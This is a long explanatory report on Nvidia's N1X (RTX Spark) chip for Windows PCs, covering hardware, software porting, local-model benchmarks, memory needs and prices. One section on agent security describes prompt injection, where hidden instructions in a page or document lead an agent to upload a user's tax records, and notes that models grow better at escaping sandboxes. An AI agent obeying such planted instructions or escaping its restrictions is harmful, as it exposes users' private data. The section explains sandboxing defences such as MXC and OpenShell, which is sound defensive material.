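Nvidia seems to be planning a smaller chip. The company has promised cheaper versions, and ServeTheHome spotted a second Spark chip on Nvidia's roadmap, with an FP4 speed of 400 trillion operations per second. HotHardware thinks this is probably the N1, and the SM counts support that. At the full N1X's clock speed, the 12-core N1, with its 20 SMs, would reach about 417 trillion operations per second. That is closer to the roadmap figure than the 333 trillion the 10-core N1 would reach or the 833 trillion the 18-core N1X would reach.

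The roadmap also shows a large and a small Spark chip in each of the next two generations, due in 2028 and 2030. If Nvidia plans the chips in pairs, the N1 is more likely to be a separate design than a GB10 with more than half of its GPU switched off. But roadmaps change, and the N1 may not arrive in time for someone who needs a cheaper machine soon.

### What changes in the hardware

Nvidia hasn't said whether the N1X contains the same dies as the GB10. In June, ServeTheHome couldn't tell whether it was a distinct chip or a renamed GB10, and noted that MSI's RTX Spark desktop looked nearly identical to MSI's GB10 machine. HotHardware called the two chips fundamentally similar, with the N1X tuned for lower power. By October, Timm had stated that the design first appeared as the GB10. Nvidia's DGX Spark specifications also match the N1X's on smaller parts, listing fourth-generation ray-tracing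 cores, one video encoder and one decoder.

Microsoft wrote in *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026) that RTX Spark PCs would have "powerful NPUs", small processors that run simple AI functions at low power. But Nvidia lists no NPU for either the N1X or the DGX Spark. MediaTek's die may contain one that the DGX Spark doesn't use, or Microsoft may have been describing its Copilot+ PC category in general terms. Either way, programs like llama.cpp run large models on the GPU.

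**Power and clock speeds.** Power readings from a GB10 machine suggest that a laptop's lower power limit should slow prefill more than decode. At 80 watts decode may lose little speed, but at 45 watts both phases probably slow down. Two laptops with the same chip can therefore differ a lot, so the power limit matters to a buyer as well as the core count. HotHardware expects short bursts well above these limits, which would help with short prompts more than with long documents. It gives the CPU's top speed as 4.1 GHz, but Nvidia hasn't published clock speeds for the N1X.

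Nvidia's product page does not give a memory bandwidth for RTX Spark. A user in the forum thread *DGX Spark vs RTX Spark* expected about 300 GB/s, compared with 273 GB/s for the DGX Spark. That is plausible, since the GB10 already supports memory of that speed.

The same forum user wrote that RTX Spark lacks the ConnectX-7 network controller. The leaked laptop motherboard didn't have one either, and Nvidia's N1X specifications don't mention it. Leaving it out saves money and power and frees eight PCIe lanes for devices such as SSDs.

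Many DGX Sparks run without a monitor, but a laptop has to drive its own screen, wake quickly from sleep and use little power when idle. Nvidia added support for G-SYNC, which matches the screen's refresh rate to the GPU's output. Refreshing a 4K screen 120 times per second takes about 4 GB/s of memory bandwidth, or 1.5% of the DGX Spark's total, so a local model would hardly slow down. Microsoft adapted the Windows scheduler, which assigns programs to cores, to the chip's 20 cores. It also worked with Nvidia on software to manage power and heat.

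The table shows which of these differences are official.

| | GB10 in the DGX Spark | N1X in Windows PCs | Confirmed by Nvidia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power limit | 140 W | 45–80 W in laptops, 140 W in desktops | Yes |
| Versions | 20 CPU cores | 20 or 18 CPU cores | Yes |
| Operating system | DGX OS (Linux) | Windows 11 | Yes |
| Memory bandwidth | 273 GB/s | perhaps about 300 GB/s | No |
| ConnectX-7 | yes | apparently not | No, but missing from its specifications |
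| Same dies | – | probably | No |

HotHardware wrote in June that RTX Spark would power both Windows and Linux PCs, but Nvidia's product page lists only Windows 11. ServeTheHome reports that GB10 machines can't run Windows. For running Linux directly on this hardware, a DGX Spark or another GB10 machine is the better choice.

### How Windows divides the memory

The CPU and GPU can both reach all of the N1X's memory, but Windows limits how much of it the GPU may use, and therefore how large a model fits. If the limit were half of the total, the GPU in a 128 GB machine could use 64 GB. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up 63.4 GB, which would leave almost no room for the key-value cache, while the other 64 GB might go unused. On the DGX Spark, GPU programs can use about 120 GB.

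Microsoft has raised the limit for computers with a lot of unified memory so that they can load larger models. It called the new limit "higher" and "smarter" but gave no figure in its announcement.

Microsoft also changed Windows to make larger memory pages more readily available in memory that the CPU and GPU share. Pages are the blocks in which an operating system manages memory, and the processor has to look up where each one is. A 60 GB model takes up almost 15 million pages of 4 kilobytes, but fewer than 30,000 pages of 2 megabytes. Larger pages therefore mean fewer lookups, which is useful for a GPU that has to read billions of weights for every token. Microsoft published no measurements of the effect.

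### Which AI software carries over

Windows on Arm can run most programs written for Intel and AMD processors through Prism, Microsoft's emulator, which translates their instructions. But HotHardware points out that Prism can't emulate drivers that run in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Nvidia therefore had to supply a graphics driver compiled for Arm.

That driver seems to be an Arm version of Nvidia's normal Windows driver. Windows Latest's *Nvidia RTX 4060 Windows 11 ARM* (2026) describes how a developer extracted it from the RTX Spark software and used it to run a desktop RTX 4060 card on a Windows Arm computer. N1X owners should therefore benefit from the updates Nvidia makes for its many GeForce customers.

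The DGX Spark's AI programs are already compiled for Arm, but for Linux, so Windows can't run them directly. A CUDA program consists of kernels for the GPU and ordinary code for the CPU. If the N1X has the same GPU as the GB10, the kernels should work unchanged, but developers have to recompile the CPU code for Windows on Arm. Until recently, Nvidia's official tools supported Arm only under Linux. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* describes the version that changed this. That version includes the math libraries that many AI programs rely on.

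Nvidia's *Port Your Windows Application to RTX Spark* advises developers of ordinary Windows software to start with emulation and then convert the parts that need more speed. A format called Arm64EC lets them mix converted and emulated code in one program.

| Software | How to run it on an N1X |
|---|---|
| llama.cpp, Ollama | Versions for Windows on Arm |
| TensorRT for RTX (Nvidia's inference software for PCs) | Version for Windows on Arm, since release 1.6 |
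| PyTorch | Nightly test builds from Nvidia |
| Torch-TensorRT (connects PyTorch to TensorRT) | Compile it from source |
| vLLM, SGLang and other Linux packages for the DGX Spark | Probably through the Windows Subsystem for Linux |

Someone who just wants to chat with a model or give it documents to read needs only the first row. Developers have more work to do. PyTorch's *Building Torch-TensorRT-RTX for Windows ARM64*, for instance, requires a test version of PyTorch and a full set of Microsoft's programming tools.

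The Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) runs Linux inside Windows. It is the obvious way to run vLLM and SGLang, since Nvidia's porting guide lists no Windows version of either. Microsoft has added WSL containers, which let a Windows program start a packaged Linux program in the background, so users don't have to set up WSL themselves. This could bring over much of the DGX Spark's software without porting. But Linux then runs alongside Windows and takes up some of the memory they share, and a developer who works mainly in Linux gains little from running it this way.

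The early software also had faults. Nvidia's *RTX Spark Developer Preview*, published before the laptops went on sale, warns that compiling and testing PyTorch could make the GPU stop responding and the computer restart. Copying data to the GPU could also be slow unless the program first locked the data in memory so that Windows couldn't move it. Slow copying would mostly make models take longer to load, since during decode the weights are already where the GPU needs them.

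Windows also has built-in AI functions that the DGX Spark lacks. Programs can use Windows to summarize or rewrite text, for example, and Windows now does this on an Nvidia GPU if the computer has one. The first model to support this is Microsoft's Phi-Silica, which has 3.3 billion weights and is small enough to run on much cheaper computers too.

### OpenShell and limits on what an agent can reach

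An agent normally has the same permissions as the person who starts it, so it can read and delete that person's files and send data over the internet, even when the model runs locally. If the agent opens a web page or document with hidden instructions, it may follow them, an attack known as prompt injection. The instructions could, for example, make it upload the person's tax records.

Microsoft's answer is Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, which it introduced in June 2026 in *Windows platform security for AI agents*. An agent's developer lists the files and internet addresses the agent may use, and Windows enforces these rules while the agent runs. For example, an agent that sorts invoices could have access to one folder and no internet connection. A malicious invoice might still confuse the agent, but couldn't make it send the other invoices to a stranger.

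MXC offers several levels of isolation. Process isolation runs the agent's code in a restricted process on the user's desktop. It is fast and suits coding agents that run many small programs, and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool already uses it. Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows account, where it can't see the user's screen or clipboard, or imitate the user's keyboard and mouse. Windows records the agent's actions under that account, so the owner can later check who changed a file.

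Microsoft acknowledges that language models are getting better at escaping from such restrictions. For riskier work, it plans to add very small virtual machines, which the processor's hardware separates from the rest of the system. In June, MXC was still an early preview, and session isolation worked only for agents that don't need a visible desktop.

OpenShell is Nvidia's program for running agents safely. Nvidia compares it to a web browser that isolates its tabs from one another. Each agent runs in its own container, and OpenShell checks every attempt to reach files, networks or passwords against the user's rules before allowing it. The Windows version relies on MXC to enforce the rules and adds tools for writing and managing them.

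Many agents use a local model for some requests and a stronger one in the cloud for others. OpenShell can also keep private requests on the computer, and disguise names and other personal details in the ones it sends out. Buying an RTX Spark PC doesn't guarantee that nothing leaves the machine, so an owner who wants that has to set the rules accordingly.

OpenShell is open source and isn't exclusive to these PCs. Nvidia already offered it for the DGX Spark and for PCs with GeForce cards as part of NemoClaw, a package for running the agent OpenClaw. MXC is a Windows feature, so it isn't specific to the N1X either. In June, OpenClaw already used MXC on Windows, while Nvidia described OpenShell as "coming to Windows".

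Neither program can detect when an agent uses its permissions badly. An agent allowed to edit a folder can ruin the files in it, and one allowed to send email can send the wrong thing to the wrong person. Protection therefore depends on how narrowly the owner or developer sets the rules, but narrow rules also limit what the agent can do.

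## October to December 2026: how fast N1X machines run local models

The first N1X laptops went on sale on October 16, 2026, and the first compact desktops on November 18. ASUS markets its desktop, the ProArt GR1X, as an "always-on home for local AI agents", according to TechPowerUp's *ASUS Announces Availability of the ProArt GR1X*. Agents write a lot of text, so people who run them notice a slow machine sooner than people who occasionally ask a model a question.

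The most useful speed figures come from StorageReview, which tests servers and workstations. It ran the same language model on an N1X, a GB10 and an Intel graphics card. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) collects the results.

### The same model on four desktop machines

StorageReview ran Qwen3.8 27B, which uses all of its 27 billion weights for every token, in the 4-bit format q4_K_M. It used llama.cpp's server program, first with one request and then with up to eight at once. The table gives output in tokens per second, and the figure for eight requests is their combined output.

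| Machine | Runs the model on | Operating system | Prompt length | One request | Eight requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS ProArt GR1X | N1X | Windows 11 | not stated | 13.1 | 40.0 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N | N1X | Windows 11 | not stated | 13.0 | 39.8 |
| Dell Pro Precision, 64 GB | GB10 | DGX OS (Linux) | 8,192 tokens | 11.0 | 35.3 |
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C | Intel Arc Pro B70 card | Ubuntu (Linux) | 8,192 tokens | 19.8 | 35.4 |

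The two N1X machines differ in speed by less than 1%. At 13 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes 38 seconds. That is bearable in a chat, but a model that first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than six minutes to begin its answer.

A dense model of this size is hard for the N1X to run quickly. The mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-120b reached about 58 tokens per second on the DGX Spark, and an N1X desktop with enough memory should reach at least that speed. Corsair's machine can't run gpt-oss-120b entirely on its card, which has 32 GB of memory. StorageReview's *Intel Arc Pro B70 review* notes that four of these cards can hold mixture-of-experts models of that size. It calls the card Intel's most promising for desktop AI, but also the most frustrating at times.

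### How close the results come to the ceiling

The highest possible decode speed for one request is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. Llama 3.1 70B takes up 42.5 GB in the same 4-bit format, or about 0.61 bytes per weight. At that rate, Qwen3.8 27B would take up about 16.4 GB.

ASUS's N1X machine has a memory bandwidth of 300 GB/s, according to さとまさ's *1.1LのミニPCで120B級LLMをローカル実行 ASUS「ProArt GR1X」、最大128GBメモリー搭載* (2026). Its cooling system, with two fans and four heat pipes, supports up to 140 watts.

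| Machine | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS, N1X | 300 GB/s | 18.3 | 13.1 | 72% |
| Dell, GB10 | 273 GB/s | 16.6 | 11.0 | 66% |
| Corsair, Arc Pro B70 | 608 GB/s | 37.1 | 19.8 | 53% |

The Intel card has about twice the N1X's bandwidth but is only 51% faster. Its low share of the bandwidth ceiling doesn't necessarily mean that it works inefficiently, because the same delay takes up a larger part of the total time when memory is faster. Corsair's machine, which has the Intel card, took 51 milliseconds per token, including at least 27 to read the weights. ASUS's N1X machine took 76, including at least 55 to read them. That leaves each machine at most a little over 20 milliseconds for everything else.

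### Why the order changes with eight requests

With batching, each round of reading the weights produces one token for every request. The next table shows the average time per round, calculated from StorageReview's results.

| Machine | Reading the weights, at least | One request | Eight requests | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS, N1X | 55 ms | 76 ms | 200 ms | 124 ms |
| Dell, GB10 | 60 ms | 91 ms | 227 ms | 136 ms |
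| Corsair, Arc Pro B70 | 27 ms | 51 ms | 226 ms | 175 ms |

The Intel card's faster memory saves at least 28 milliseconds per round compared with the N1X. That is enough to make the Intel card faster when a round takes 76 milliseconds, but it matters much less when a round takes 200. Most of the time in those longer rounds goes to work that grows with the number of requests, and this work grew more on the Intel card than on the two Nvidia chips.

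Some of the added work is reading eight key-value caches instead of one. The Intel card's memory is twice as fast, so reading the caches probably didn't hold it back. The card probably didn't run out of memory either, because the weights leave about 15 GB free for the caches, and spilling into the PC's main memory would have cut the speed much more.

The remaining explanation is arithmetic, which the card may do more slowly, or llama.cpp may use the card less well. Developers have spent years tuning llama.cpp for CUDA, which it uses on Nvidia chips. On Corsair's machine it used SYCL, an open programming standard that Intel supports. StorageReview's totals don't separate the effects of hardware and software, so a better SYCL version of llama.cpp could change the order again.

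Prefill may also explain why eight simultaneous requests produced only about three times as much output per second as one on the Nvidia chips, since batching doesn't reduce the arithmetic for each prompt. Each request to Dell's machine had an 8,192-token prompt and produced 1,024 tokens. Earlier DGX Spark tests make a prefill speed of 1,000 tokens per second plausible. At that speed, prefill would take 8 of the 93 seconds with one request and 66 of the 232 seconds with eight, if StorageReview's figures cover the time from sending the prompt to the last token.

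The machines differ little for someone who runs eight agents at once. Each agent gets about 5 tokens per second on the N1X and 4.4 on the other two machines. The N1X takes 100 seconds to generate eight 500-token answers together and about five minutes to generate them one after another.

NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (2026) introduced PAIR (Personal AI Router), a program that distributes requests across the RTX PCs in a home. This could help with many separate requests without the fast network connection that two DGX Sparks need to share one model.

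### Is the N1X faster than the GB10?

With one request at a time, ASUS's N1X machine was 19% faster than Dell's GB10 machine. The N1X machine's memory bandwidth is 10% higher, which explains about half of the lead. StorageReview tested the two machines under different conditions, so the rest may not come from the chip itself.

The N1X machines ran Windows and the Dell ran Linux, with different drivers. More importantly, StorageReview gave the Dell long prompts but didn't state the prompt length for the N1X machines. If the N1X prompts were short, those machines spent less time on prefill and read smaller caches.

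Under the prefill assumptions above, Dell's machine spent 8 seconds on prefill and 85 seconds writing 1,024 tokens, or roughly 12 tokens per second. Memory as fast as the N1X's would raise this to about 13.3, slightly more than ASUS's machine achieved. Prompt length and memory speed could therefore explain the whole gap, and the results are consistent with the two chips having the same silicon. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* assumes they do and describes RTX Spark as the GB10 combined with Windows.

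The comparison between the Corsair machine and the GB10 is fairer. StorageReview's Corsair review also includes a Dell GB10 machine with 128 GB of memory. It reached 11.2 tokens per second with 8,192-token prompts, also under Linux, and the Intel card was 77% faster.

### What a draft model could add

None of StorageReview's single-request results exceed the ceiling, which suggests that it didn't use speculative decoding with a draft model. Speculative decoding can affect speed much more than the choice between an N1X and a GB10.

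OpenZeka's *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark* reports a main result of 48 tokens per second on one machine, using SGLang and a draft model called DFlash2. That is almost three times the GB10's ceiling for ordinary 4-bit decoding with one request. But OpenZeka used different software and varied the number of simultaneous requests, so its result isn't directly comparable with StorageReview's 11 tokens per second.

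Nvidia measured a doubling of llama.cpp's speed with Qwen3.6 27B on an RTX 5090. If the N1X gained as much on Qwen3.8, it would generate about 26 tokens per second for a single request instead of 13. The N1X is well suited to speculative decoding because most of its arithmetic hardware otherwise sits idle while generating text. The gain should be largest for predictable text such as code.

In September, Nvidia advertised local inference up to 1.9 times as fast with further changes to llama.cpp and vLLM. Multiplying such figures together could overstate the total speedup, since each is a best case and both may include some of the same improvements.

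### Laptop or desktop, plugged in or on battery

*I tested NVIDIA’s RTX Spark in an ASUS mini PC* (Hunt and Bowden, 2026) examines how much a desktop's better cooling and higher power limit (140 watts, compared with at most 80 in a laptop) improve performance. The ASUS mini PC generated AI images nearly 22% faster, apparently compared with an RTX Spark laptop.

Image generators usually start with random noise and refine the whole picture in several steps. In each step, the GPU can use every weight on thousands of parts of the picture, so arithmetic limits the speed, as it does in prefill. The gain is much smaller than the increase in power because a higher clock speed also requires a higher voltage. As a rule of thumb, power rises with the cube of the clock speed:

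**(140 W ÷ 80 W)^(1/3) = 1.20**

The rule predicts that a chip with 75% more power runs about 20% faster, close to the 22% that Hunt and Bowden found.

Prefill should benefit about as much. The DGX Spark's best result for gpt-oss-120b was 2,438 tokens per second, so a 10,000-token report takes about four seconds to read. At 80 watts, a laptop would need about five seconds if llama.cpp runs as well under Windows. At 45 watts, the rule gives a further loss of 17%. The true loss is probably larger, because the memory and other parts of the chip also use power, leaving less for the GPU.

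Decode depends less on power, so a plugged-in laptop with 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth may come close to the 13 tokens per second of ASUS's desktop. The desktop's higher power limit is a weak reason to choose it for someone who mainly chats with one model, but that limit matters more for long documents, large codebases and images.

The early laptop reviews cover battery life only partially. Chiappetta (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, calls it "decent". Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week* leaves out battery life and heat because the embargo allowed only performance results before the launch.

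If the chip draws 80 watts and generates 13 tokens per second, a 500-token answer uses about 0.85 watt-hours. That is less than 1% of the 99.9 watt-hour battery in MSI's RTX Spark laptop. At 45 watts and the same speed, the answer would use about 0.5%. Asking occasional questions on a train would therefore use little of the battery, not counting the power that the screen and the rest of the computer use anyway.

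Tom's Hardware and Windows Central both tested the top configuration of Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra, and Tom's Hardware specified that it had the full 20-core chip. Their results are a poor guide to the 18-core version, at least for prefill and images.

### Compared with AMD and Apple

Tom's Hardware used llama.cpp to compare the GB10 with AMD's Strix Halo, which also combines a CPU and a large GPU with unified memory. The GB10 was much faster in prefill and usually faster in decode, especially with long contexts. The results were closest for Gemma 3 27B, a dense Google model the same size as Qwen3.8 27B.

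The close result makes sense because Strix Halo's memory bandwidth of 256 GB/s is only 6% lower than the DGX Spark's. Strix Halo's ceiling for Qwen3.8 27B is about 15.6 tokens per second, compared with 18.3 for the N1X. Someone who asks a dense model short questions may hardly notice the difference between the two, but someone who runs a coding agent with long contexts will notice it more.

Long contexts also affect energy use. In another part of its test, Tom's Hardware had the DGX Spark and a Strix Halo machine each write 4,096 tokens with a gpt-oss model. With an empty context, they used about the same energy. At the longest contexts, the Strix Halo machine took twice as long as the DGX Spark and used twice as much energy per token. These results are for the DGX Spark, but an N1X desktop should have a similar advantage.

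Machines with AMD's newer Gorgon Halo offer 192 GB of memory, according to *Asus ProArt GR1X joins a crowded RTX Spark field* (Amir, 2026). The N1X supports at most 128 GB.

Apple may be the more important rival for laptops. Windows Central writes that Nvidia wants to compete directly with the MacBook Pro and win over the AI developers who use it. Apple's M5 Pro has 307 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and the M5 Max has up to 614 GB/s. By the same calculation, they could run Qwen3.8 27B at no more than about 19 and 37 tokens per second, respectively.

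These are limits rather than test results, but bandwidth has predicted speed well before. Raschka found that gpt-oss-20b ran equally fast on the DGX Spark and on a Mac Mini with an M4 Pro, which both have 273 GB/s of memory bandwidth. An M5 Pro should therefore generate text about as fast as an N1X, and the fastest M5 Max perhaps twice as fast. Bandwidth doesn't show which of them processes long prompts faster.

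### What reviewers thought of it

Most reviewers liked the N1X as a chip for local AI. HotHardware's Chiappetta credited it with "class-leading" AI performance in laptop benchmarks, and Tom's Hardware was more impressed by its performance in local AI than in games. Windows Central called the chip "a beast, but not at everything". All three reviews were published on October 15, the day before the laptops went on sale, and Tom's Hardware and Windows Central had had their laptops for only about a week.

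HotHardware had earlier judged nearly the same hardware quite differently. Its *Dell Pro Max GB10 Review* lists "sluggish" language model performance among that machine's weaknesses. The N1X's memory is at most about 10% faster, which isn't enough to turn a sluggish chip into a leading one. The reviewers were probably comparing the two chips with different machines. Dell's GB10 box is a specialized AI computer, which buyers may compare with fast graphics cards or servers. The N1X review is about laptops, most of which can't hold a large model in GPU memory.

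Qwen3.8 27B runs at 13 tokens per second on an N1X machine. This is slow compared with a fast graphics card, but many laptops can't run the model at a usable speed.

Timm also tested a laptop, the ASUS ProArt P16, and names unified memory as its highlight. In *First look at the Asus ProArt P16 powered by Nvidia's RTX Spark*, Quijano (2026) praises the same laptop's "serious GPU muscle" but calls its software ecosystem only "promising". This distinction is sensible because PyTorch and vLLM still need a lot of setup on these machines.

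The desktop reviews are more divided, mostly over whether the machine is worth buying. Bithrey (2026), in *Asus's Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC impressed me*, found the GR1X's local AI performance impressive and its graphics faster than any laptop version's, but criticized its price and port selection. Hunt and Bowden also weighed the extra speed against a much higher price. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Nvidia's RTX Spark mini PC* calls the machine brilliant but says the "AI tax" is optional for most people.

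The Polish review *Test ASUS ProArt GR1X. Komputer przyszłości, którego dziś prawie nikt nie potrzebuje* (Łysoń, 2026), based on several days with the 64 GB version, has the harshest headline. It describes the machine as a computer of the future that almost nobody needs today. That judgment is more about demand than speed. It is fair for people who only ask a chatbot occasional questions, but it applies much less to those who have to keep documents private or want agents to work all day without a charge for every token.

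## Late 2026: which models fit and what local inference costs

Buyers can't add memory to an N1X machine later, so they have to work out in advance how much they need. The estimate has three parts:

**memory needed = weights + key-value cache + Windows and other programs**

The weights are the easiest part, at about 0.61 bytes each in the 4-bit format q4_K_M and 0.56 in Nvidia's NVFP4.

### How large the key-value cache gets

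Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. For every token, each attention layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to judge which earlier tokens are relevant and then combines their values. The layer does this in several parallel "heads", each with its own lists. The size of the cache is therefore:

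**2 × attention layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens**

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that is 131,072 bytes per token, so a conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up 17 GB of memory, as Patel and Singh also calculated.

| Model | Cache per token | At 32,768 tokens | At 131,072 tokens | At 1 million tokens |
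|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131 KB | 4.3 GB | 17 GB | 131 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 328 KB | 10.7 GB | 43 GB | 328 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 KB | 1.2 GB | 4.8 GB | 37 GB |

The figures in the last column are theoretical, since these three models accept at most about 131,000 tokens, but they show how little the cache's size depends on the number of weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is the largest model in the table and has the smallest cache, because half of its 36 layers attend to only the last 128 tokens and its attention heads use vectors half as long as Llama's. Many programs can store the cache in 8 bits per number instead of 16, which halves all of these figures.

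### Which models fit in which machine

Windows, a browser and a few other programs might take 8 GB, and a moderately long conversation another 4 GB for the cache and working data. That would leave 12 GB for weights on a 24 GB machine, 20 GB on a 32 GB machine, 52 GB on a 64 GB machine and 116 GB on a 128 GB machine. In the table, "barely" means the owner has to close other programs or keep conversations short.

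| Model, in a 4-bit format | Weights | 24 GB | 32 GB | 64 GB | 128 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 GB | barely | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16 GB | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen3.6 35B (mixture of experts) | 21 GB | no | barely | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 GB | no | no | yes | yes |
| gpt-oss-120b (mixture of experts) | 63 GB | no | no | no | yes |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B (mixture of experts) | 68 GB | no | no | no | yes |
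| Mistral Medium 3.5 128B | 72 GB | no | no | no | yes |
| Qwen3 235B (mixture of experts) | over 120 GB | no | no | no | no |

These are best cases, because Windows limits how much of the memory the GPU may use.

A model that fits in memory can still be too slow to use comfortably. Mistral Medium 3.5 needs all 72 GB of its weights read for every token, so at 300 GB/s it generates at most about four tokens per second. gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super are much better choices for a 128 GB machine.

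Of the models in the table, only Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, needs 64 GB and no more. The newer models have either about 30 billion weights or about 120 billion. A 64 GB machine therefore can't run a better class of model than one with less memory, but the extra memory is useful for running Qwen3.8 27B in an 8-bit format, for very long conversations or for keeping two models loaded at once.

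### 64 GB against 128 GB in the same box

In November 2026, StorageReview compared the 64 GB and 128 GB versions of Dell's GB10 computer. Voltgrid News reports that the two performed alike until the 64 GB version ran out of memory at 58.8 GB. This is expected, because unused memory doesn't make a chip faster. The operating system and hardware probably used the remaining 5 GB or so.

gpt-oss-120b, at 63.4 GB, is just too large for the smaller version. A computer that runs out of memory can keep part of a model on its SSD, but this is extremely slow. In StorageReview's *Dell Pro Max with GB10 Review*, the SSD delivered about 6 GB/s, compared with 273 GB/s for the memory. If a model that uses all its weights had 5 GB of them on the SSD, reading those would add almost a second to every token. A mixture-of-experts model would suffer less, since it needs only some of the missing weights each time.

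The Dell machine runs Linux. A 64 GB Windows machine will probably reach its limit sooner.

### What the 18-core N1X is for

Nvidia at first limited the 18-core N1X to 32 GB of memory. A laptop with that much can hold gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3.8 27B in memory alongside ordinary programs. Either model is good enough to summarize documents, answer questions about private files or help with short pieces of code.

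A graphics card with 24 or 32 GB of its own memory can hold the same models as an N1X with 32 GB and run them several times as fast. The N1X's usual advantage over such a card is that it can hold larger models, but with 32 GB it loses that advantage. The 18-core version is best understood as a thin laptop with a strong GPU that can also run small models. Running a 120-billion-weight model requires the 20-core version with 128 GB, which is much more expensive.

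### Can it really run a 120-billion-weight model with a million tokens?

When Nvidia announced RTX Spark in June 2026, it said the chip could run 120-billion-parameter models "with up to 1 million tokens context". A million tokens is several thick books or a large codebase. Nvidia did not name the model or the number format, and the claim depends heavily on both.

A model with 120 billion weights has to be in a 4-bit format. The weights take up 240 GB in 16-bit form and 120 GB in 8-bit form, which leaves no room for a cache. HotHardware couldn't run an 8-bit version of the similar-sized Qwen3.5 122B on a 128 GB GB10 machine, where it counted 102.4 GB as available to the model. In NVFP4, a 4-bit format, 120 billion weights take up 67.5 GB. This leaves 35 to 52 GB for the cache, depending on whether the model can use 102 GB or 120 GB. For a million tokens, that is 35 to 52 KB per token.

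Llama 3.1 70B needs 328 KB per token, so a model built like it would miss the target by a wide margin. gpt-oss-120b needs 37 KB and might barely fit, but OpenAI didn't build it for such long contexts.

Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Super meets the requirements. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion weights that uses 12 billion per token and supports a context of up to a million tokens. Nvidia had promoted it for local agents on the DGX Spark and RTX PCs a few months before announcing the RTX Spark, so this is very likely the model Nvidia had in mind.

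Nemotron 3 Super's design keeps its cache small. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), about a model built on top of it, explains that it alternates between attention layers, expert layers and Mamba-2 layers. Only the attention layers add to the cache, because they store a key and a value for every token. A Mamba-2 layer keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so it needs no more memory after a million tokens than after a thousand.

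Suppose such a model has eight attention layers, each with two key-value heads of 128 numbers:

**2 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes = 8,192 bytes per token, or 8.2 GB for a million tokens**

Weights and cache then take up about 76 GB. The real total would be somewhat higher, because developers usually store the most sensitive layers with more bits per weight, but it would still fit in a 128 GB machine.

Nvidia's claim is therefore credible for one kind of model, in a 4-bit format, on a machine with 128 GB. It is false for most other models of that size and for every N1X machine with less memory.

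The 4-bit format may reduce accuracy only slightly in this case. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super in NVFP4 from the start instead of compressing it afterward. For its successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the NVFP4 version kept a median of 99.62% of the 16-bit version's accuracy across 36 benchmarks. Losses on individual tasks could still be larger.

Speed is the bigger problem. At the DGX Spark's best prefill speed for gpt-oss-120b, 2,438 tokens per second, reading a million tokens takes about seven minutes. Nemotron 3 Super uses more than twice as many weights per token, so 15 minutes is more realistic, and the attention layers slow down as the text gets longer. The program can keep the cache for further questions about the same text, but if the user changes something near the beginning, the model has to reread everything after the change. Decode also slows down,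 from a ceiling of about 44 tokens per second with a short prompt to about 20 if the chip also has to read 8.2 GB of cache for each token.

### What the machines cost

RTX Spark laptops started at $2,599 when pre-orders opened in October 2026, according to Roach (2026), in *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices*. Machines with 128 GB cost far more. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) lists prices from the manufacturers' US stores on November 28:

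| Machine with 128 GB | Chip | SSD | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMKtec EVO-X2 | AMD Strix Halo | 1 TB | $3,499.99 |
| Beelink GTR9 Pro 495 | AMD Strix Halo | 2 TB | $4,799 |
| ASUS Ascent GX10 | GB10 | 1 TB | $5,999 (sold out) |
| Microsoft Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | N1X | 2 TB | $5,999.99 |
| Dell Creator Edition Desktop | N1X | 2 TB | $7,590 |
| Dell Pro Precision with GB10 | GB10 | 2 TB | $7,901 |

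Dell's two machines are the cleanest comparison between the N1X and the GB10 because they have the same memory and storage. The GB10 version costs $311 more, includes a ConnectX-7 network controller, and runs Linux instead of Windows. ConnectX-7 cards alone sell for several times that difference, so the GB10 version is a good deal for buyers who may link two machines later. Other buyers can save the $311 by choosing the N1X version.

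The price gap with AMD is much larger. The GMKtec with a 2 TB SSD costs $3,649.99, which is $2,350 less than Microsoft's machine. Both can hold the same models. The extra money buys CUDA and faster prefill, but only slightly faster decode.

People who need more memory than Nvidia offers can also buy an AMD machine, GMKtec's EVO-X5 Pro, which has 192 GB and costs $6,799, according to Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026). That is $35 per gigabyte, compared with $47 for Microsoft's N1X machine. In ServeTheHome's llama.cpp tests, the EVO-X5 Pro was only as fast as a good Strix Halo machine, so the extra money buys more memory but not more speed.

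### Why the DGX Spark got more expensive

Computers usually get cheaper as they age, but the DGX Spark has done the opposite.

| Date | Price of the 128 GB DGX Spark |
|---|---|
| January 2025 (announcement) | from $3,000 |
| October 2025 (first sales) | $3,999 |
| February 2026 | $4,699 |
| October 2026 | $6,995 |

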